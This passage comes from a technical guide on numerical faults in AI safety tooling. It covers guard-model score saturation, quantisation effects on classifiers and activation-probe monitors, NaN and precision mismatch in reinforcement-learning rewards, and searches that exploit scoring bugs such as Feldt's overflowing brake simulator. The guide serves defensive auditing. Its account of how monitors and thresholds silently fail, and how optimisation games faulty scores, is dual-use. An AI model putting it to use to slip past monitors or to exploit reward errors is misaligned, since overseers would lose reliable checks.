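- It can distort a valid answer. If the flagged weight and the total weight are both 0.000001, the ratio is 1, but adding 0.000001 to the denominator makes it 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, that turns a block into an allow.
- It can create the zero it was meant to prevent, if the denominator can be negative and happens to equal minus the constant.
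- It turns 0/0 into 0. An answer with no words to score then looks harmless, although the program has checked nothing.

It is safer to test the denominator before dividing and decide what a zero means. An average over no words should return "check failed", or "nothing to score" if the calling program has a rule for that result. When the numerator and denominator are both positive and may be very large or very small, the program can subtract the denominator's logarithm from the numerator's and take the exponential of the difference.

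### *Beyond NaN*

A system of equations Ax = b has no unique solution if the matrix A is singular, and a computer may return NaN or meaningless values even if A is only close to singular. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022; AAAI 2023) studied neural networks whose last layer solves an optimisation problem with such equations as constraints. The earlier layers compute A from the input, so the input can determine whether a solution exists.

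The team tested a synthetic assignment task, a Sudoku variant that the network reads from an image, and a planner that sets a car's speed from a traffic sign. They searched for inputs that would make the output NaN, and the best of their three search methods succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials, depending on the task. They had full access to the networks' weights, so the results don't show that an outsider could find such inputs.

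The usual remedy is again to add a small constant, this time to A's diagonal. Wong and colleagues point out that this is reliable only for square matrices with no negative eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue equals minus the constant, adding the constant makes the matrix singular.

Their own defence limits the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The singular values measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions, and a singular matrix has at least one that is zero. An extra layer computes these values and raises any that are too small, so the ratio never exceeds a chosen bound B. If the values are 5 and 0.001 and B is 100, the layer raises 0.001 to 0.05.

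With this layer in place, none of the searches produced a NaN at any of the four bounds tested, from 2 to 200. The layer took less computing than the optimisation. It often improved accuracy too. The Sudoku network got 96% of cells right with the bound B at 10, against 91% without the defence. But on one synthetic task, the average error rose from 4.43 to 11.53 with B at 10. It fell to 3.93 with B at 200, so the bound needs tuning for each task.

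The defence guarantees a finite answer but not a correct one, because the network now solves a slightly different problem. The paper bounds the relative error by the original condition number divided by B. For a condition number of a million and a B of 100, the bound allows an error 10,000 times the size of the answer, which is too loose to be useful. The paper suggests passing the error estimate to later programs so that they can decide whether to use the result. Few text classifiers contain an optimisation layer, but the status field recommended earlier for failed checks could carry the same warning after any similar repair.

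### Saturated probabilities

For a classifier with two answers, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. If d is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This function, called the sigmoid, approaches 1 as d grows but never reaches it. Its computed value does reach 1 when d is large enough, because every number format has a largest value below 1 and the computer rounds results close enough to 1 up to 1.

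| Format in which the program stores p | Largest number below 1 | p becomes exactly 1 when d is above about |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 16.6 |
| float16 | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| bfloat16 | 0.9961 | 6.2 |
| E4M3 | 0.9375 | 3.4 |

The bfloat16 figure applies even if the program computes the sigmoid in float32 and converts only the result. The largest bfloat16 value below 1 is about 0.9961, so results above the midpoint, about 0.998, round to 1. The sigmoid passes that midpoint at d = 6.24.

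Rounding a score to 1 does no harm if the threshold is 0.8, because the message is still blocked. It matters when someone needs to tell high scores apart. Suppose 3,000 messages a day score exactly 1 and a review team can read 200 of them. By the model's estimate, a message with d = 7 has about one chance in 1,100 of being harmless, and one with d = 15 has about one chance in 3.3 million. Both have the same score after conversion to bfloat16, so neither a threshold nor sorting by score can prioritize the second.

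High thresholds can also stop working. The only bfloat16 probability above 0.999 is 1. If the program converts the threshold to bfloat16 as well, 0.999 rounds to 1, and a rule that blocks scores above the threshold never blocks anything.

Floating-point numbers are much denser near zero than near 1, so low probabilities keep their order when rounded. At d = 10, the probability of harm rounds to 1 in bfloat16, but the probability of safety is 0.000045, which is well within the format's range. Storing the probability of harm therefore loses distinctions among the inputs scored most harmful, and storing the probability of safety loses them among the inputs scored safest.

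Rounding near 1 is a problem for classifiers that report the probability of "safe", because guard models tend to err by scoring harmful content as safe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that most of the models it tested missed harmful content more often than they flagged harmless content. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 50% of the harmful prompts on one benchmark and 43.3% on another, while wrongly flagging only 5% and 2.4% of the harmless ones. To catch more harmful prompts, an operator has to separate those that look very safe from those that look slightly less safe, but both may have a stored score of exactly 1.

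### Thresholds on logits

The sigmoid always increases with d, so a threshold of p on the exact probability is equivalent to a threshold of log(p / (1 − p)) on d.

| Threshold on the probability of harm | Same threshold on d |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

The operator can still enter 0.8 in a settings page, and the program converts it once, in 64 bits. The decision then needs no exponential at all:

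```
if either logit is not finite:          check failed
d = "unsafe" logit − "safe" logit
if d is not finite:                     check failed
if d <= 1.386:                          allow
otherwise:                              block
```

The explicit tests matter more for a logit than for a probability, because a logit has no fixed range that would expose a bad value. The program can still compute a probability for display, but it should log d so that an auditor can apply a different threshold later. A classifier with more than two categories can use a category's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits, which equals d when there are only two categories.

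Moving the threshold helps only if the logits are precise. bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If both logits lie in that range, their difference d can only be a multiple of 0.125, so the probability can't take any value between 0.5 and 0.53. Converting the finished logits to float32 doesn't restore the lost precision. The program has to convert the model's last internal values and the weights of its output layer to float32 first, and then multiply them in float32. For two words, this takes only about 8,000 multiplications in a model with 4,096 values per position.

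Quantising the output layer can make the logits invalid as well as less precise. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes a system for training language models using an 8-bit format. When the developers also quantised the output layer, the logits became NaN and the generated text degenerated, but the program still exited normally. Keeping that layer in bfloat16 removed the NaNs, though the developers did not establish the cause.

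A list of layers to leave unquantised can be wrong. One version of vLLM accepted partial matches of layer names, so an entry meant for one component also exempted another with a similar name. The mistake happened to leave a layer in higher precision than intended. Anyone who relies on such a list should check the format of each layer in the loaded model.

### Zero gradients that looked like robustness

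Saturation can also mislead people who test a classifier. Many robustness tests use the gradient, which shows how a small change in the input would change the score. The slope of the sigmoid is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at d = 0 and about 0.0009 at d = 7. At d = 20 in float32, p is exactly 1 and the slope is exactly 0, so the gradient no longer shows which way to change the input. The test then fails to change the verdict, and the classifier appears robust.

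Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause a wrong label). An existing test fooled a network trained this way in only 0.45% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the training had mainly inflated the logits, whose average magnitude rose from 5.8 to 482. The large logits made the network harder to test because they distorted the quantities that guided the original test and made the gradients of the final probabilities vanish. When Carlini and Wagner adjusted the test for the scale of the logits, it succeeded on 96.4% of images, which showed that the training had not made the network harder to fool.

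If a safety classifier reportedly withstood every gradient-based test, an auditor should check how many of the gradients were exactly zero and count those cases as untested.

### Quantised safety classifiers

Quantisation changes every logit slightly, but several measurements suggest that safety classifiers usually tolerate it well. Red Hat AI published two quantised versions of Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model, one with 4-bit weights and one in 8-bit floating point. On AART, a set of harmful prompts, the original model missed 22.4%, the 4-bit version 23.9% and the 8-bit version 22.5%. On two sets of harmful text from the AdvBench collection, the 4-bit version missed 30.1% and 6.2%, compared with 29.1% and 6.9% for the original.

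These three sets can't show a change in false alarms. The published figures imply that every item the original model flagged was harmful, which suggests that the sets contain no harmless examples.

The 8-bit result agrees with a much larger study of general ability. In *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran over 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models and called 8-bit floating point effectively lossless. With fewer bits, the guard model that Wang and Li compressed responded 3.7 times as fast and needed less than a quarter of the memory.

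However, some combinations of model and quantization method fail almost completely. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested chat models on harmful questions and sorted their answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, 8-bit floating point and AWQ, which compresses only the weights, changed each share by less than one percentage point. SmoothQuant, which also compresses activations, raised the invalid share from 0.2% to 99.8%.

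The unsafe share fell from 6.9% to zero in the same test, so someone who saw only this number would have thought the model had improved. Gemma is a chat model, not a classifier, but if a guard model broke in this way, it would never write "unsafe", and a program that blocks only when it sees that word would allow everything.

### Monitors that read a quantised model

Some monitors use a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger model. If an operator quantises the larger model after training the probe, the probe receives slightly different inputs from those it was trained on.

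Most studies measure the effect with AUROC, also written AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals, then altered the models without changing the probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran a similar test with probes that detect unsafe prompts. In the table, INT8 stores values as 8-bit whole numbers and NF4 is a 4-bit format. GPTQ and AWQ compress only the weights, while W8A8 uses 8 bits for both weights and activations.

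| Study | Model | Quantisation | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B | INT8 and NF4 | −0.002 (median) |
| Duan | Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ and AWQ | −0.006 (median) |
| Duan | Qwen2.5-7B | W8A8 | −0.006 (median) |
| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-7B | INT8 | −0.003 (mean) |
| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | −0.002 (mean) |
| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-3B | INT8 | −0.023 (mean) |
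| Bakker and Louizos | Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | −0.036 (mean) |

In Duan's 840 tests of quantisation, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases and never dropped below 0.70, his threshold for an unusable probe. Fine-tuning the model caused drops of 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases.

The larger losses on Qwen2.5-3B came mostly from one of the six layers that Bakker and Louizos monitored, so an average over layers can look acceptable even when one layer is a bad choice. Their alternative probe uses all six layers together and represents each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs. It lost at most 0.003 on the same quantised models.

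*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how clearly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separates harmful from harmless content internally, and found a change of at most 4.4% between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found larger losses among individual features, the patterns of activity that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model. With 6-bit integers, the model became slightly better at predicting text, but only 51.3% of its active features survived, and weak ones were the most vulnerable. A probe that combines thousands of values can average out damage that would disable a monitor that relies on a single feature.

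### Thresholds after quantisation

A stable AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor with a fixed threshold is still accurate, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If quantisation adds the same amount to each score, the order stays the same but more scores cross the threshold. In a test on constructed data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026), a uniform shift left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Such shifts are plausible in practice because some quantisation methods add small offsets to a model's internal values.

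*TamilEOT* (2026), for example, presents a model that detects when a caller has finished speaking. The developers quantised it to INT8 in two ways. Dynamic quantisation, which chooses the scaling factor for each input, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Static quantisation fixes the factors in advance from sample recordings. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while the AUC moved only from 0.904 to 0.899. The model still ranked inputs almost as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. In the larger model, ranking worsened too, with the AUC falling from 0.922 to 0.792. The developers attribute this to a range of activations too wide for their 256 sample recordings to cover.

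The clearest evidence on fixed thresholds for safety probes comes from updates to the monitored model rather than from quantisation. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer or further-trained version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that would increase daily false alarms from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons.

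The repair is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the changed model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, the new threshold brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored set must be large enough to estimate the rate precisely. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold flags only 10, and chance could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

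A new threshold can't restore a signal that quantisation has weakened. In Varshney's constructed data, resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. He also found that the internal direction associated with refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rotated measurably under simulated 4-bit quantisation, but not detectably at 8 bits. After a reset, the false-positive rate would look correct whether quantisation had caused a shift or weakened the signal, so the operator also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the quantised system still catches.

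## Checking rewards before they train a model

A bad reward is harder to undo than a badly placed threshold. An operator can move a threshold the same day they find the problem, but by the time anyone notices a bad reward, training has already used it to update the model's weights.

Reinforcement learning from a reward model makes a language model's high-scoring answers more likely. A popular method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several answers to the same prompt. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, gives the usual formula. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward R and divides by the group's standard deviation:

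A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If four answers have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The normalised reward is then 1.73 for the last answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training makes the last answer more likely and the other three less likely.

A reward passes through six steps on its way to the weights, and each one needs its own check.

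| Step | What to check |
|---|---|
| Reward model's output | It is finite, within the expected range and stored in float32 |
| Combined reward | No failed part has silently dropped out or become 0 |
| Normalised reward | The group's rewards differ by more than rounding noise |
| Token probabilities | The programs that generate and train agree on them |
| Gradient | It is finite |
| Weights | The update changes them, and in the right direction |

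### NaN in a group of rewards

Suppose the reward model returns 0.2, 0.4, NaN and 0.9. The mean is NaN, so all four normalised rewards are NaN, including those for the three answers the model scored correctly. A single infinite reward has the same effect, because the mean becomes infinite and infinity minus infinity is NaN. With 64 prompts and eight answers to each, one bad score among the 512 can ruin the whole update.

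Training libraries differ in how they handle NaN rewards. TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, lets a reward function return no value for answers it doesn't apply to, such as a poem given to a maths checker. In TRL's 2025 releases, the GRPO trainer stored the missing value as NaN and added up each answer's rewards with a sum that skips NaN. It couldn't distinguish these values from NaNs that a reward model produced by accident, so it skipped those too. If one model gives an answer 0.9 for helpfulness and a second should give it −1 for harm but returns NaN, the total is 0.9 instead of −0.1. When every reward for an answer is missing, the sum is 0 and TRL prints a warning.

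verl, another widely used library, took an ordinary mean in its 2025 GRPO code, so a NaN spread to the whole group. It also skipped any weight update whose gradient had a non-finite norm (overall size). That protects the weights, but the run can carry on for days without learning anything. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, mention a run in verl whose gradient norm became NaN after 1,200 steps, which stopped all further updates.

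Stable-Baselines3 offers a wrapper, `VecCheckNan`, that checks rewards, observations and actions and can stop the run with an error that shows where the bad value came from. But the developer has to add it.

Replacing NaN with 0 is risky because reward models often have no fixed zero point. If three answers in a group score −3, −4 and −5, and the fourth scores NaN, replacing the NaN with 0 gives the fourth answer the highest reward. Its normalised reward is 1.60, so training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers.

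| Response to a NaN reward | Cost |
|---|---|
| Score the answer again in float32 | A second pass through the reward model, for failed answers only |
| Leave out the answer and normalise the rest | Training no longer discourages answers that break the reward model |
| Leave out the whole group | The other answers in the group go to waste |
| Stop the run | The processors sit idle until someone finds the fault |

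A sensible order is to score the answer again from its original text, leave out its group if scoring fails again, and stop the run if the share of omitted groups exceeds a limit. The program should log which answers could not be scored. If most of them are very long, for example, the model will learn little from prompts that call for long answers because their groups are left out.

### Rounding noise and near-zero variance

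Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rewards of 9.01 and 9.03 both round to 9.0, while 9.04 rounds to 9.0625. The 0.02 difference between the first two rewards disappears, and the 0.01 difference between the last two grows to 0.0625.

If a group contains only rewards of 9.01 and 9.03, the rounded rewards are all equal and their standard deviation is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero. Most libraries add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

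The opposite error does more damage. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the reward model scores them in different batches and returns 1, 1, 1 and 1.0078. The last value is the next bfloat16 number above 1. The standard deviation is only 0.0034, so the last answer's normalised reward is about 1.7 and the others' is −0.58, exactly as with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Rounding noise has become a full-strength training signal. (Libraries that divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation get 1.5.)

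The small constant prevents this only if it is much larger than the rounding step. Adding 0.0001 barely changes the bfloat16 result. In float32, where the step above 1 is about 0.00000012, the same constant reduces the last answer's normalised reward to about 0.0009. Storing rewards in float32 takes only four bytes per answer, so there is no reason to use a smaller format. The output layer also has to run in float32, as it does for a classifier's logits.

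Float32 doesn't help with noise from other sources, because the division enlarges any small difference. The table compares several ways of treating the group 1, 1, 1, 1.0078.

| Treatment | Last answer's normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.73 | Noise counts as much as a real difference |
| Add 0.0001 to the standard deviation | 1.68 | Almost none, but almost no benefit in bfloat16 |
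| Add 0.1 to the standard deviation | 0.06 | Real signals weaken too: 0, 0, 0, 1 gives 1.41 instead of 1.73 |
| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation (here 0.5) | 0.012 | A few extreme rewards weaken the signal for every prompt |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.006 | Prompts with widely spread rewards dominate, and the learning rate must suit the reward scale |
| Skip groups with a standard deviation below 0.01 | none | The answers go to waste, and real but small differences are lost |

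Qi and colleagues subtracted only the mean. For a reward model with continuous scores, doing that or setting a minimum spread seems the safer default. The problem hardly arises with rewards of exactly 0 or 1, because two such rewards are either equal or differ by 1.

verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, documentation from June 2026 for a library that trains image generators and similar models, describes a training run that failed because of unwanted variation within groups. The generator injected random noise at different stages for different images of the same prompt, so equally good images could receive different rewards, even though rounding was not the cause. The average standard deviation of the rewards grew from 0.07 to 0.10, the mean score fell from 0.78 to 0.62, and the run failed after 28 steps. When all images on a processor shared the same stages, the standard deviation fell from 0.022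 to 0.014 and the run was still going well after 181 steps.

### Reward clipping

Many programs clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This keeps one extreme reward from shrinking the differences between the others when the rewards are normalised. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 100, the first three normalised rewards are −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55, so training hardly distinguishes between them. If the rewards are first clipped at 5, those three become −1.18, −0.51 and 0.17.

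Clipping rewards at 5 causes saturation, since rewards of 6 and 9 both become 5. An auditor should check the share of rewards exactly at a limit, which tends to rise as the model improves.

Clipping must also come after the test for non-finite values. If it comes first, it turns plus infinity into 5, so a failed calculation receives the highest possible reward and looks like an ordinary number in every later check.

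### Two programs that disagree about the same answer

The normalised reward multiplies a gradient that depends on the probability the model gives to each token. Large training systems usually compute this probability twice. A generator built for speed, such as vLLM, computes it while writing the answers, and a separate trainer then recomputes it for every token and updates the weights.

The trainer and the program that writes the answers load the same weights but compute different probabilities, because they add numbers in different orders, combine operations differently and sometimes use different number formats. The trainer therefore updates a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers.

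Small differences can compound over a long answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% higher than the generator's for each of 5,000 tokens, it would be about 148 times higher for the whole answer. Real errors partly cancel, but some tokens differ a lot. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, found that the average difference in each batch was small, but the largest difference in log probability was close to 1, which means one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

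*MiniMax-M1* reported early on that the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities kept the reward from growing during training. The developers checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer. When they ran that layer in float32, the correlation between the probabilities increased from above 0.9 to above 0.99, and the reward began to grow. They had not seen the problem in smaller models with more conventional designs.

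A float32 output layer does not always prevent collapse, a sudden and lasting loss of performance. Qi and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it failed. Qi's team attributed the problem to bfloat16 itself and switched both programs to float16, whose rounding step is one-eighth the size. This made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

The main test used 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound training method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. Ordinary GRPO in bfloat16 peaked at 73% in one library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Training in float16 reached 99%. Float16 also outperformed bfloat16 on larger models and on mixture-of-experts models.

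An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Before training, with answers limited to 8,000 tokens, the same model scored 50.4% in bfloat16, 50.6% in float16 and 51.5% in float32 on one maths test.

The usual alternative to changing the format is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the generator's. Some of these weights are very large, so programs cap them or discard the affected tokens or answers. Qi and colleagues found that capping token weights only delayed collapse. Discarding whole answers with extreme weights prevented collapse, but the model learned slowly and stopped at 95%. They also point out that, even with weighting, training optimises the trainer's version of the model, while users will get the generator's.

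### Disagreement over the cause

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in float16 and saw much the same collapse as in bfloat16. The mismatch grew during training, along with the noise in the gradient, but stayed small when they cut the learning rate to a tenth. They concluded that the mismatch is mainly an optimisation problem. Their remedy halves the learning rate at regular intervals, timed by the point early in training when the average answer suddenly becomes about three times as long. In their experiments, capping token weights prevented collapse and most other corrections failed, which is nearly the reverse of what Qi and colleagues found. No single correction seems reliable across models and settings.

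Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) examined a case where higher precision in the trainer made training worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model had the trivial task of learning to write shorter answers. It learned to do so within 100 steps when the trainer and generator both used bfloat16. At the same learning rate, it did not learn when the trainer used float32 and the generator used bfloat16.

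A safeguard in GRPO explains this. The trainer divides a token's current probability by its probability when the answer was written. If the answer has a positive normalised reward and this ratio exceeds 1.2, the trainer sets the token's gradient to zero, on the assumption that training has already raised the token's probability far enough. If the reward is negative, it does the same when the ratio falls below 0.8. But a rounding difference of 0.25 in log probability gives a ratio of 1.28 before training has changed anything. At step 3, the safeguard was zeroing the gradients of 13.5% of tokens in the failing run and 1% in the matched run.

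Hugging Face tested this explanation by widening the limits until they never applied. The model then learned, even though the mismatch remained. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for this setup, but the explanation can't account for every collapse. Many trainers put their own recomputed probability in the denominator, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 whatever probability the generator computed, and those runs collapse too.

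Zhong and colleagues isolated the mismatch most directly, by building a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit and changing nothing else. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the ordinary generator, the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching generator, it rose to 0.753. They also counted how many token probabilities moved the wrong way in a smaller model, down when the normalised reward was positive or up when it was negative. During the first ten steps, 17.3% did with the ordinary generator and none did with the matching one.

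Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of error. Their router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it selects. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding explained the many small disagreements between the generator and the trainer, while differences in expert selection greatly amplified the rare large ones. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy: recording the generator's selections and reusing them in the trainer.

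Yu and colleagues also derived a formula for the importance weight:

k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

Here p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. If e^ε is 2, a token with p = 0.1 has a weight of 1.9, but one with p = 0.99 has a weight of only 1.01. A fixed cap therefore acts mostly on tokens the model was unsure about. It was replaced with a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which tightens as p approaches 1, where λ is a constant.

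This correction also had a rounding problem. For near-certain tokens, the gap between the cap and 1 was smaller than the rounding step of the stored log probabilities, so the cap was cutting off rounding errors. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 29.0% to 34.8% once the gap had a minimum size.

The newest explanation is that the trainer and the generator round at different points. A program can round to bfloat16 after every operation, or it can combine several operations, keep the intermediate results in float32 and round once at the end. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, found that training was stable when both programs used the same method, whichever it was, and collapsed when they used different ones. They then made the trainer round where the generator does, but only in the part of the model that encodes each token's position. This prevented collapse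 in all four models they tested, even though the average mismatch fell by only 3% to 22% in the three models where they measured it. Adding precision only in another part increased the mismatch in two of those three.

These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Zhong and colleagues and Ke and colleagues kept the learning method fixed and removed all or part of the mismatch. The collapse went away, so the mismatch is a real cause of it. Zhang and colleagues showed that the way training proceeds can enlarge the mismatch, and that float16 is not always enough. Nearly all of this work used maths problems with automatically checked answers, and Ke and colleagues tested only one family of models. The mismatch enters after scoring, so it should affect any kind of reward, but no comparable experiment on a safety reward model appears to be public.

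| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| float16 in both programs | Overflow becomes possible, and the trainer must rescale the loss to keep small gradients from vanishing |
| float32 generator with a bfloat16 trainer | Generation takes nearly three times as long |
| Importance weights | About 25% more training computation in common implementations |
| Same rounding positions in one part of the model | 0.9% to 2.0% more training computation |
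| Same rounding positions in three parts | 5.3% to 10.9% more training computation |
| Lower learning rate | Slower learning |
| Bit-for-bit identical arithmetic | Slower generation and much engineering work |

For the arithmetic to be identical, it must also not depend on the number of processors that share the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measured how much token probabilities differed between hardware configurations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one maths test, the average of the largest differences was 0.032. Making the arithmetic independent of the batch size barely changed this average, which fell to exactly zero only when the order of addition was also independent of the number of processors.

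### Measuring the mismatch before the first update

The easiest test to run is at step 1, before any update. The generator and trainer still have identical weights, so the generator's recorded probabilities should equal the trainer's. The test has to use the generator's records, because the ratio between two of the trainer's own calculations will be 1 even if the generator and trainer are badly mismatched.

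verl-omni's documentation describes a bug that this test exposed. The program computed probabilities from float32 values but stored those values in bfloat16. When the trainer used the stored values, the average ratio was 0.99996 instead of 1, which looks harmless, yet the safeguard was already cutting off about 12% of the terms, all of them on the lower side. Storing the values in float32 reduced this to about 9%. The rest came from differences between the two programs' code.

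Averages can also hide problems later in a run. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps while two standard measures of average divergence stayed nearly flat. A log should therefore include the largest differences and the share of tokens outside the limits, separately for positive and negative normalised rewards.

### Gradients and stored weights

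Most trainers limit the gradient's norm before each update. If the norm is NaN, PyTorch's `clip_grad_norm_` by default multiplies every gradient by NaN, which spreads one bad value to the whole model. Setting `error_if_nonfinite=True` makes the function raise an error instead, which stops the run.

In float16 training, the program that scales the loss normally skips any update with non-finite gradients and lowers its scaling factor, on the assumption that the factor was too large. A NaN reward triggers the same response. If the factor keeps falling, an engineer should check the rewards before blaming float16.

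Even a correct update can be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1, and typical updates in this kind of training are about a thousand times smaller than 0.001. In Hugging Face's experiments, a model with bfloat16 weights failed to learn at a learning rate of 0.000001 but learned at 0.00001. The standard remedy is to keep a float32 master copy of the weights, which takes 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

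The generator may still run on a bfloat16 copy, which lags behind. A weight of 1.0 needs about 3,900 updates in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. Smaller weights change sooner, but after the first update in Hugging Face's test, less than 1% of the generator's weights had changed.

### The sign error of 2019

Every check so far would pass a reward with the wrong sign, since −0.9 is as finite and precise as 0.9. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study of training language models on human ratings, describes what happened when a coding error unrelated to rounding gave the reward the wrong sign.

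The researchers were training a model to continue texts in a positive tone, using a reward combined with a penalty for drifting away from natural language. Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still kept the text fluent while pushing it towards the lowest ratings.

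The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The raters kept scoring as instructed, and their scores pushed the model further toward explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production.

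An automatic test can catch the same mistake earlier. The team keeps a few pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, runs them through the complete reward code, and checks that the better answer gets the higher normalised reward. It then runs one small update on a copy of the model and checks, with the generator, that the better answer has become more likely and the worse one less likely. This second check is needed because a sign can flip after normalisation, in the loss or in the optimiser. The test takes minutes, and the team should repeat it after every change to the training code, since a routine clean-up introduced the 2019 bug.

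## Protecting scoring code from search that exploits numerical error

In ordinary use, rounding raises some scores and lowers others, and the errors have little to do with which candidate is better. But search tends to discard the candidates that rounding has scored too low and generate more like the ones it has scored too high.

Suppose a fault in the scoring code gives one candidate in a million a perfect score. Someone who scores 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of encountering it, but a search that scores a million has a 63% chance, and one that scores ten million will almost certainly find it. In an evolutionary search, if offspring inherit whatever triggers the fault, the candidates that exploit it can also multiply. With a population of 1,000 where the best 100 each produce ten offspring, one such candidate can become 10, then 100, then the whole population in three rounds.

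Small errors cause a milder version of the same effect. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and each score contains a random error, the candidate with the largest upward error wins. With normally distributed errors, the winner's score will be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average.

Training against a learned reward model is also this kind of search, but the best-documented numerical exploits come from searches with handwritten scoring code.

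### Feldt's aircraft brakes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but smoothly. A simulator calculated the forces, and a candidate scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

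Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

The fault was in the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. Some candidates braked so hard that the force became too large for the program to store, and the stored value rolled over, sometimes to zero. Zero force would not harm the pilot or the equipment, so the simulator gave a perfect score to brakes that would have applied an enormous force.

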